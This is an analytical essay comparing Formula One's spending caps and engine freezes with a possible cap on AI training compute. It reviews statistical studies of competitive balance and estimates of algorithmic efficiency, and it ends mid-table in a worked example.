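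Before the season, Cook's *Mercedes and Red Bull tipped to blow away F1 rivals in 2026* reported German press claims that both companies had found a way around a new limit on how far the engine compresses its fuel and air. The engine would comply while the car was stationary but reach a higher compression ratio on the track, which could add up to 15 bhp. If the claim is true, former Mercedes engineers may have taken the idea or the relevant knowledge to Red Bull, or the two companies could have found it independently.

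The current rules also let a new manufacturer spend an extra $12 million in each of its first two years of preparation and $6 million in the third, before adjustments for inflation and the manufacturer's circumstances. It gets the same test-bench hours that the 2026 manufacturers had at the same stage, and it is exempt from the compulsory factory shutdowns until a year after the FIA confirms its entry. General Motors, which plans to race its own engine from 2029, will still face a harder start than Red Bull did, because its rivals will already have raced and improved their power units for three seasons.

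## What statistical studies of competitive balance show

Competitive balance is economists' term for how evenly matched the competitors in a sport are. Several economists have measured it in Formula One, and one study covers every season from 1950 to 2024. Most of these studies measure how close or unpredictable the racing was, not whether the same team stayed in front. None separates the effect of the cost cap from that of other rules.

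### What the indices measure

The economists Budzinski and Feddersen distinguish competitive balance within a race, within a season and between seasons. A sport can be balanced in one of these ways but not in another.

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated the points are within a season. To calculate it, researchers square each team's share of the points and add up the results. If three teams take 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If their shares become 40%, 35% and 25%, it falls to 0.345, close to the minimum of 0.333 for three equal teams. The minimum depends on the number of teams, N, so researchers often use a version that runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single team taking everything:

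Normalised index = (index − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

A falling index is a sign of convergence, but the index can't measure whether the leader keeps its lead. If three teams have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.38. It stays at 0.38 if the team with 20% takes 50% the next year and the other two take 30% and 20%. Bourg, in *Socio-economics of sport*, makes the same objection to measures of spread in general.

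Spearman's rank correlation compares the finishing order in two seasons. With n teams, the formula is:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

It equals 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if the order reverses. The table shows both measures for the constructors' championships of 2022 to 2024.

| Team | 2022 points | 2023 points | 2024 points |
|---|---|---|---|
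| Red Bull | 759 (1st) | 860 (1st) | 589 (3rd) |
| Ferrari | 554 (2nd) | 406 (3rd) | 652 (2nd) |
| Mercedes | 515 (3rd) | 409 (2nd) | 468 (4th) |
| Alpine | 173 (4th) | 120 (6th) | 65 (6th) |
| McLaren | 159 (5th) | 302 (4th) | 666 (1st) |
| Alfa Romeo, later Sauber | 55 (6th) | 16 (9th) | 4 (10th) |
| Aston Martin | 55 (7th) | 280 (5th) | 94 (5th) |
| Haas | 37 (8th) | 12 (10th) | 58 (7th) |
| AlphaTauri, later Racing Bulls | 35 (9th) | 25 (8th) | 46 (8th) |
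| Williams | 8 (10th) | 28 (7th) | 17 (9th) |
| **Herfindahl index** | 0.219 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| **Rank correlation with the year before** | – | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Both measures miss the most striking features of these seasons. Red Bull won all but one race in 2023, and McLaren beat Ferrari by only 14 points in 2024, yet the Herfindahl index hardly changed, because the champion's share of the points fell while the top four teams' share rose from 80% to 89%. The rank correlation was slightly higher in 2024, when the title changed hands, than in 2023, when Red Bull kept it. This correlation gives Haas's rise from tenth to seventh the same weight as McLaren's from fourth to first. Whether the champion kept its title is still the best measure of lead persistence.

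Lap times measure convergence more directly than points do. Researchers can measure the spread of lap times with the standard deviation or the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two laps picked at random, divided by the average lap time. A simpler measure is the qualifying gap between the fastest car and the second, fifth or tenth fastest.

### Race results since 1950

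Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, compared the starting and finishing orders of all 1,125 championship races from 1950 to 2024. They scored each race by the share of driver pairs whose order reversed between start and finish, so a higher score means a less predictable race. A race with 20 cars has 190 pairs, so if only the first two drivers swap places, the score is 1/190, or about 0.005.

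They also tried giving more weight to changes near the front. In one version, a swap between the first two cars scores 0.053 and a swap between the last two scores 0.003. The long-term pattern was much the same with every weighting. By this measure, races in the past two decades have been less balanced than ever before.

Most of the major rule changes had a visible effect, especially in their first year, though recent effects have been smaller. This fits the championship record, in which four of the six changes of champion since 2007 came in the first season of a reset. But a rule change can mix up the order within races without changing the champion. Petróczy and Csató also studied drivers rather than teams.

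Petróczy and Csató looked for lasting shifts in competitive balance with the Bai–Perron test, which fits a separate trend line to each stretch of years and chooses the dividing dates that leave the smallest errors. It found breaks in 1965, 1981 and 1992. The 1965 season was the last with 1.5-litre engines. In 1981 the sport restricted the sliding skirts that sealed the underside of the car, and the teams signed the first Concorde Agreement, the sport's main commercial contract. No comparable change occurred around 1992, and Petróczy and Csató suggest that falling breakdown rates explain that break. They repeated the test with four minimum stretch lengths and three weightings, and found three breaks in eight of the twelve combinations.

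The lack of a break after 1992 is weak evidence about the cost cap's effect. The main test could not place a break in 2021, because each stretch had to contain at least 15% of the 75 seasons, or about 11, and the data include only four seasons under the cap. The test still found no break in 2021 at its most permissive setting, which allowed stretches of about four seasons, but a trend line through four points is too uncertain to rule one out.

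Petróczy and Csató's formal test found no break in competitive balance when the V8 engine freeze began in 2007, or at any other point from 1993 to 2019. Peeters and Wesselbaum (2023) had earlier studied those years and linked a decline in balance from the mid-2000s to the early 2010s with rule changes that included engine restrictions. However, they picked out their turning points of 2005, 2011 and 2019 by eye, and the first came two years before the freeze. There is therefore only weak evidence that the freeze made races more predictable.

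Falling breakdown rates lower this measure even if the cars' relative speeds stay the same. When the leader of a 20-car race retires and drops to last, 19 pairs change order, which adds 0.1 to that race's score. As cars become more reliable, this happens less often and the sport looks less balanced. Engine freezes may have contributed to this effect, since they still allowed reliability fixes.

Qualifying results lead to a different conclusion because they exclude most of the effect of breakdowns. Autosport's *When was Formula 1 most competitive* compared qualifying gaps over 877 races up to 2013 and found them smallest in the 1970s and in the last dozen or so years of the data. The later period includes most of the V8 freeze and overlaps with the decades that Petróczy and Csató found least balanced. Both results can be right, because if the cars are almost equally fast but rarely break down,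 the gaps will be small and the finishing order will still be predictable.

### Lap times before and after the 2022 rules

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from an undergraduate honours thesis at East Carolina University. *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance* (Prince, 2023) compares race lap times in 2021 with those in 2022, when the FIA introduced cars meant to race more closely, and controls for differences between drivers, tracks and laps. The standard deviation of lap times fell by 8.8% and the Gini coefficient by 6.8%.

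The front of the field did not get measurably closer. Prince found no detectable change in the share of total lap time that the fastest 20% of laps made up. The slowest 5% of lap times got shorter, while the rest got longer. Lee, Prince and Zeager have since compared the same two seasons in a paper in press at *Applied Economics* in 2026 and, according to Petróczy and Csató, also found that the slowest drivers became quicker while faster drivers lost time.

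The shrinking average gap reflects convergence among the slower cars. Over the same two seasons, the title passed from Mercedes to Red Bull, and the champion's winning margin rose from 5% to 27% of its points.

Comparing 2021 with 2022 can't show what the cost cap did when it began, because the cap applied in both seasons. The difference between the seasons may include some delayed effect of the cap, along with the effects of the engine freeze and the new cars. Thousands of laps can establish precisely how 2022 differed from 2021, but they can't show which rule was responsible, because they all come from one pair of seasons.

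### Studies of spending and points

The most direct attempt to measure the cap's effect is also a student thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, which Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024) wrote for their master's degree at Copenhagen Business School. They analysed every race from 1998 to 2023, using regressions, the normalised Herfindahl index and Spearman's rank correlation to examine balance within races, within seasons and between seasons. They called the effect of the financial rules ambiguous and found no evidence that the rules had improved any of these three kinds of balance.

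That is not strong evidence that the cap failed, because only three of the 26 seasons had a cap, and Foghsgaard and Nymand warn that the 2022 technical rules obscure its effect. Their result does count against a large and immediate improvement in competitive balance. A slow shift, as richer teams used up the advantages they had already paid for, would be hard to see by 2023.

Changes in the scoring system also distort comparisons of points across many seasons. From 1991 to 2002, the winner took 10 of the 26 points available in a race, or 38%. Under the current scale, the winner takes 25 of 101, or 25%. A Herfindahl index based on the original points would fall for this reason alone, so researchers need to apply one scale to every season.

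In a 2022 master's thesis at the University of Lausanne, *Critical analysis of competitive balance in Formula 1 motor racing*, Tajana examined budgets from 2010 to 2021 and found that points were more concentrated when budgets were. Points became slightly more evenly distributed over the period, but races became more predictable.

A cap should help poorer teams if money improves results, but part of the correlation between money and results may exist because success brings in prize money and sponsors. Tajana had only 12 yearly observations, and the cap was in force for just one of them.

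There is even less statistical evidence about the voluntary spending agreement of 2009. Judde, Booth and Brooks (2013) studied the seasons from 1950 to 2010, which include only one full season under the agreement. According to Petróczy and Csató, the 2013 study found that rule changes in general kept championships undecided for longer but had little effect on long-term dominance.

No peer-reviewed study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2021 cap. The paper by Lee, Prince and Zeager comes closest, but it examines the 2022 car rules.

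### How much of a team's strength lasts

If differences between teams last for many years, a limit on current spending will take a long time to change the order. *Formula for success* (Bell, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated how long these differences last by separating the effects of drivers and teams on race scores from 1979 to 2014. This is possible because some drivers change teams, so the same person races in different cars.

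| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between teams | 0.066 | 11% |
| Changes within a team from year to year | 0.042 | 7% |
| Differences between drivers | 0.017 | 3% |
| Everything else that affects a single race | 0.468 | 79% |

The study is best known for attributing 86% of performance to the team and 14% to the driver. Those percentages are shares of the first three rows only, where the team's 0.066 and 0.042 make up 86% of the total. *Bayesian Analysis of Formula One Race Results* (van Kesteren and Bergkamp, 2022) restates the 86% as the constructor's share of all the variance in points, which is much too high, because the team accounts for about 18% in a single race.

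Over a season, though, the team matters far more, because luck tends to average out. If the variation in the last row were independent between cars and races, it would add 0.468 ÷ 40, or about 0.012, to the variation in a two-car team's average score over 20 races. The two team rows add up to 0.108, nine times as much. So a team with a better car can lose many races and still be very likely to win the championship.

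About 61% of the team effect in these figures was lasting, which Bell and colleagues round to two-thirds. In data going back to 1950, the lasting part was only half, though teams were harder to define in the early decades. A team with a lasting advantage tends to be strong but doesn't necessarily stay first. This matches the championship, where the same four teams filled the top four places in 2019 and 2025 but the title moved among them.

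Bell and colleagues' model was poor at forecasting. Using team performance from 2014, it predicted that McLaren's drivers would do very well in 2015, but McLaren had switched from Mercedes engines to Honda's new one and had a dreadful season. A team's past strength is a poor guide to its future results when a major part of the car changes.

*Drivers of Success* (Lindner, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) models how drivers' and constructors' performance changed from race to race, using qualifying times and race results from 160 Grands Prix between 2014 and 2021. It found that constructors' performance changed more than drivers', and sometimes more abruptly. Mercedes began the period far ahead, while Red Bull improved gradually. The model also understated how often Max Verstappen and Red Bull finished in the top two in 2021, so it would probably predict too early that a dominant driver and team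 will fall back.

The model can't measure convergence in seconds, because Lindner and colleagues divided each car's gap to the average qualifying time by the standard deviation of times in that session. If every gap halved, the scores would stay the same. Like Bell and colleagues' study, the model also provides almost no evidence about the cap, since only the last season in its data was capped.

### Why the effects are hard to separate

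In 2021 and 2022 the FIA introduced the cost cap, the sliding scale for aerodynamic testing, new car rules and the engine freeze. Motorsport Week's *FIA outline pros and cons to F1 cost cap* (2023) credited the cap and the car rules jointly with bringing most teams closer together behind Red Bull. Because the four changes came so close together, the championship results can't show how much each one contributed.

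A regression on yearly data has the same problem. In data that end in 2023, the cap applies from 2021 and the new cars race from 2022. Only 2021 has the cap without the new cars, so the estimate of the cap's effect depends on that one season. That season was also unusual, because teams had built much of their knowledge and equipment before the cap.

Formula One also changed how it shared its income. *Revenue allocation in Formula One* (2019) reports that the prize fund was about $1 billion in 2019 and that the sport's owner, Liberty Media, planned to divide it in a way that would make smaller teams more competitive. Straw (2026), in *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots*, lists a more equal division of commercial income and the sport's economic boom alongside the budget cap. The first two would help a poor team spend closer to the cap. If such a team improves, the extra income may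 have helped it as much as the limit on its rivals' spending.

The timing of rule changes creates a further bias. Mastromarco and Runkel's 2004 working paper, *Rule Changes and Competitive Balance in Formula One Motor Racing*, modelled the FIA as deciding whether to change the rules before the teams compete under them. Petróczy and Csató report that a later study by Mastromarco and Runkel found that rule changes between 1950 and 2005 usually followed unbalanced seasons and that balance then improved. But an unusually one-sided season will often be followed by a closer one even if the rules stay the same, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the rule change with some of that improvement.

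There are also very few championships to study. Since 2007 the champion has lost six of 19 title defences, three of them in the five seasons after 2021. If the six losses were spread at random, there would be about a 15% chance of at least three falling in those five seasons. The cap was already in force in 2021, and including that season raises the probability to about 26%. The more frequent changes of champion could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for the two resets in those years.

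### A comparison that could isolate the cap

The budget cap forced Mercedes to cut its spending deeply, while Williams hardly had to cut. A researcher could use each team's percentage gap to the fastest car in qualifying to test whether the teams with the largest cuts lost the most speed relative to the rest. Every team faced the same new car rules and engine freeze, so comparing teams would remove much of the effect of those rules.

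If rich teams respond to rule resets differently from poor ones, a researcher could credit the spending cap with some of a reset's effect. The resets of 2009 and 2014 offer a check because the FIA had no spending cap then. If rich teams lost ground in those years too, the researcher would have to subtract the usual effect of a reset before crediting the cap.

The effect of the testing scale is harder to separate from that of the cap, because rich teams usually finish near the top, so the scale cuts their testing time while the cap cuts their spending. Ferrari was an exception. It was one of the biggest spenders but finished sixth in 2020, so it was allowed more testing than Mercedes the following year. If the cap mattered most, Ferrari should have lost ground to the smaller teams much as Mercedes did, whereas a strong effect from testing should have helped Ferrari. One team can't settle the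 question, and the comparison would also need pre-2021 spending figures that cover the same costs as the cap.

The FIA could produce much better evidence by changing the size of the cap while the technical rules are stable. It cut the cap by $5 million during such a period, in 2023, but the cut was less than 4% and teams had known about it in advance.

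## Studies of AI progress when training compute is limited

There has been no worldwide cap to study, so researchers have estimated how much AI developers gain from better methods at a given amount of compute, and modelled what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The estimates are based on real AI models but vary widely. The forecasts depend even more on assumptions, especially about whether better methods help small training runs as much as large ones.

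### Measuring progress at a given amount of compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. If matching last year's best model takes a quarter of the FLOP this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The gain can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

The simplest way to estimate the yearly gain in training efficiency is to choose a level of capability and track how much compute models needed to reach it. Epoch AI's Anson Ho warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that such estimates often depend on a few models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

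Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used far more data. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and it averages 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

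The estimated gain depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. A low k means that compute explains less of the improvement in AI and better methods explain more.

Other researchers have used different measures. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Scher (2025) tracked the compute needed to reach set levels of capability. The table gives their estimates, whose ranges come partly from Ho's essay, along with Ho's best guess.

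| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5 times | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Combined benchmark score | 9 times | 3–40 |
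| Ho's best guess | All stages of training | 10 times | 2–50 |
| Scher | Compute for set levels of capability | 20 times | 2–200 |

Some of these differences come from what each estimate includes. Estimates based on text prediction cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use post-training to improve the model, for example by teaching it to reason through problems. Ho's guess of 10 times a year includes post-training. He also thinks efficiency may have risen faster in recent years, in which case an average from 2012 to 2023 would understate the recent rate.

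Some errors also affect several estimates at once. Ho and Besiroglu's method assumed that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, but their efficiency differs. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

Ho makes a rare comparison between two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. He notes that gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, and he calculates that efficiency rose by a factor of two to five each year between them. Large gains are therefore possible at fixed compute, at least while other developers are free to train larger models.

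That condition matters because developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. If a worldwide cap stopped anyone from training a larger model, distillation could let developers match existing capabilities with less compute, but could not by itself let them exceed those capabilities.

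### What a cap would do to the pace of progress

Ho and colleagues estimated that if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would raise their capability score by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The score has been rising by about 0.55 a year, so the central estimate implies that progress would continue at more than half that rate. The calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements just as fast.

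Whitfill and colleagues doubt that they would, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They studied the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. In their model:

Growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Here, s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how much faster algorithms improve when experimental compute grows faster.

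In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the effect of a cap depends on whether it covers experiments. The paper cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency has grown 3.5-fold a year, freezing only the size of training runs would cut growth in the time horizon by a little over half. Freezing experimental compute as well would bring that growth down towards zero.

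Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute at a roughly steady rate, which supports the training half of the equation. They did not test their assumption that experimental compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress in algorithms.

The distinction between training and experiments also affects who stays ahead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. A cap on the size of each run would not restrict most of the rest, so a rich developer could still test many more ideas than a poor one.

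### Whether a fixed budget can catch up with a growing one

Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of better algorithmic efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, because it takes less compute. The performance effect lets the developers with the most compute reach higher capabilities than before. Without a cap, both can happen at once, so the number of capable developers can grow while the leaders stay ahead.

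Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that the leaders' advantage would nevertheless become small. They measured performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, and assumed that:

Loss = 1,070 × (effective compute)^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, so the competitors approach a common ceiling. In the model, two developers start with $1,000 each. Every year they get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and their algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. One developer keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. The table follows from these assumptions.

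| Year | Growing budget | Loss above 1.7 with the fixed budget | Loss above 1.7 with the growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. An older estimate of how loss falls with compute would delay the peak to about year ten.

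A cap would make the gap shrink faster by holding back the leader, while the developer with $1,000 would be no better off. If the leader's training compute stopped growing after year five, the same formula gives a gap of about 0.05 in year ten instead of 0.09.

The model assumes that both developers always have equally good algorithms, so it can't be used to test whether a leader could stay ahead under a cap by keeping better methods to itself. It also assumes that their AI systems learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers now train AI systems on tasks where the systems learn by trial and error, which may not have the same limit.

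A small gap in loss can also matter a lot in practice. If one model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and another 80%, they will complete five steps in a row 59% and 33% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. The gap in benchmark scores closed quickly between the best models and those that cost between $0.50 and $1 to process a million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. But when they used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to stay the same or widen, and they called the data inconclusive. The first comparison is about who can afford to use a good model, not who can train one.

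### Improvements that work best at large scale

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements.

Most of the improvements helped only a little, usually by less than a factor of two. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

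Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early form of the Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. The total is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over roughly a decade might be just 20 times. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same improvements than those with small budgets, even when the methods were public.

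Under a cap, a rival that can afford the largest permitted training run would gain as much as the leader from a method that works better in larger runs, because the leader could no longer use a larger run than the rival. But a rival with much less compute would still gain less, so a cap set far above what most developers can afford would do little for them.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 results therefore extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's trend would greatly change the total, and better tuning might have improved the LSTM.

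Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. He says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. A compute cap would not stop them from outspending poorer rivals on data.

### Whether progress would stop at the cap

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of scale-dependent progress. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. They replace it with:

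Capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100. When A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the training runs are too small to make use of the better algorithms. Capability stops rising at T², and rivals that keep improving eventually catch up with the leader.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason this might not happen. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to train ever larger models. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Progress could then continue, and the developer best at finding those methods could stay ahead.

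Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for experiments on such small models. The results make a slowdown under a cap more plausible but can't establish where progress would stop.

### How much compute new ideas need

A cap could also slow progress by making new methods harder to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the FLOP used in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

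About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The same was true with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the innovations used almost no FLOP, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of those nine still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, used hardware with more than six times the capacity of eight H100s.

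The original Transformer experiments used about a hundredth of that capacity. So researchers could have developed the Transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' study, under Barnett's hardware limit. But they might not have recognised how valuable it was, because its advantage is much smaller in small training runs.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation. He left out failed attempts and most later tests of whether a method still worked at large scale, so the innovations took more compute to develop than he counted. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and abandoned poor ideas sooner. His list also gives every innovation equal weight and excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

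Barnett tested limits much tighter than a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, and such a cap would leave room for far more of these experiments. But among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continues, a cap that hardly affects research at first could become a serious obstacle later.

### Three ways for a poorer developer to catch up

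Developers already compete with very unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It examines whether companies with less compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

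Inventing is the only one of the three that could put a poorer company ahead. A company short of compute has a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several influential methods. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Starting salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer and the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI expects the richer companies to keep finding more of the important ideas.

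Copying is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek may have used about a tenth as much compute for its version, R1, as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Copying still requires working out the details and training a new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy their rivals, most easily when those rivals publish their work.

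Learning from a rival's model helps poorer companies most, because the leader has already paid to develop the capabilities they want. Epoch AI thinks this can cut the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy and the savings vary between tests. Models trained this way can still fall short of the original. On a difficult science test, R1 scored 71.5%, while models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. A leader can also limit what rivals learn by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers.

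Epoch AI doubts that the three methods together can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Under a cap, they might not have to, because a rival that could afford to train at the cap could make its final training run as large as the leader's. The rival would then mainly need to match the leader's methods and data, though it would still have less compute for experiments.

The leader may also get more help from AI in its own research, since it has the best models and can run more copies of them. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to make research about 15% more productive for this help to keep progress accelerating without more compute or researchers.

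Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Claude has gained about 16 points since early 2025, so productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the benefit per point is increasing. Even if the benefit per point is below the 15% threshold, AI that speeds up research would help a leader more than its rivals until the rivals had equally good models.

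### The lag between open and closed models

Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers often have less compute than the companies behind the best closed models, so the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how well competitors with less compute keep up. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this lag as roughly constant, even though the leaders' advantage in training compute had grown.

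The comparison between open and closed models is only a rough guide, because companies can move from one group to the other. Meta, once the best-known supporter of open models, was moving towards closed ones. Many of the leading open models also come from Chinese companies, which face American restrictions on buying advanced chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

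A steady lag despite unequal compute suggests that copying and distillation have helped poorer developers keep pace with the leaders, but not catch up. If poorer developers lag mainly because they have less compute, a cap they could afford to reach would shorten the lag. It would do so much less if the leaders' researchers, data and unpublished methods matter more than compute.

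## Which parts of the racing record carry over to an AI training cap

Under Formula One's freezes and spending limits, champions have often lost their titles, but usually to another strong team. Anyone who expects the same of AI developers under a training compute cap has to accept six premises:

- The cap restricts about as much of the work as the racing limits do.
- The leader's existing advantages wear out.
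- Returns diminish as everyone approaches a common ceiling.
- Rivals can see and copy what the leader does.
- Something occasionally makes old work obsolete.
- One regulator can hold everyone to the limit.

Nobody appears to have tested these premises in print. The closest comparison, Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026), recommends the FIA's methods to financial regulators but does not discuss limits on AI training.

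### What a training cap leaves free

A cap on the size of each training run restricts one part of AI development, as an engine freeze restricts one part of a car. Developers could still spend freely on researchers, data and experiments, so the cap would be much looser than Formula One's cost cap. During the last engine freeze, teams with the same Mercedes engine finished anywhere from first to last. Results could vary as widely among AI developers with equally large training runs.

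An engine freeze is an imperfect match for a training cap, because a manufacturer can't redesign a frozen engine, whereas an AI developer could use better methods in every new model. The fuel-flow limit of 2014 to 2025 is a closer match. It capped how much fuel an engine could burn per hour but let manufacturers find ways to get more power from that fuel. Mercedes's rivals closed a large gap in power by 2019, but Mercedes pulled well ahead again in 2020, so the shared limit didn't determine whether the gap would shrink or grow.

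OpenAI spends only a small part of its research compute on final training runs, and Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The final runs' share of the operations actually performed may be larger, because failed jobs and waiting leave hardware idle during experiments. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares model development to chemistry, in which a company tries many mixtures before it settles on a formula. Under a cap on single runs, a rich developer could test many approaches and use the best one for its largest permitted run.

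A cap on all research compute would be more like Formula One's limits on wind tunnels and airflow simulation. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a yearly cap of this kind for each company, with a rising tax on companies that come close to it. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model.

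The allowance would cover failed runs and producing synthetic data. But a company could try to record research as customer use, or split into several companies. Formula One teams' engineering divisions created a similar problem under the cost cap.

Neither kind of cap would cover the compute that runs finished models for customers. Some models give better answers when they work longer on a question, so a developer with more chips could get better results from an equally good model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

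### An example with a tenfold difference in compute

Suppose the leader can use ten times as much compute as its rival for its largest training run. It is also four months ahead in methods, and better methods make training three times as efficient each year. Its advantage in effective compute is:

Advantage = compute ratio × (yearly gain in efficiency)^(lag in years) = 10 × 3^(1/3) ≈ 14.4

A tenfold gap in total compute is realistic, since Epoch AI found a larger one between Anthropic and two Chinese companies combined. The threefold gain is near the low end of published estimates. The table shows how a cap changes the result.

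| Case | Compute ratio | Advantage in methods | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 1.44 | 14.4 |
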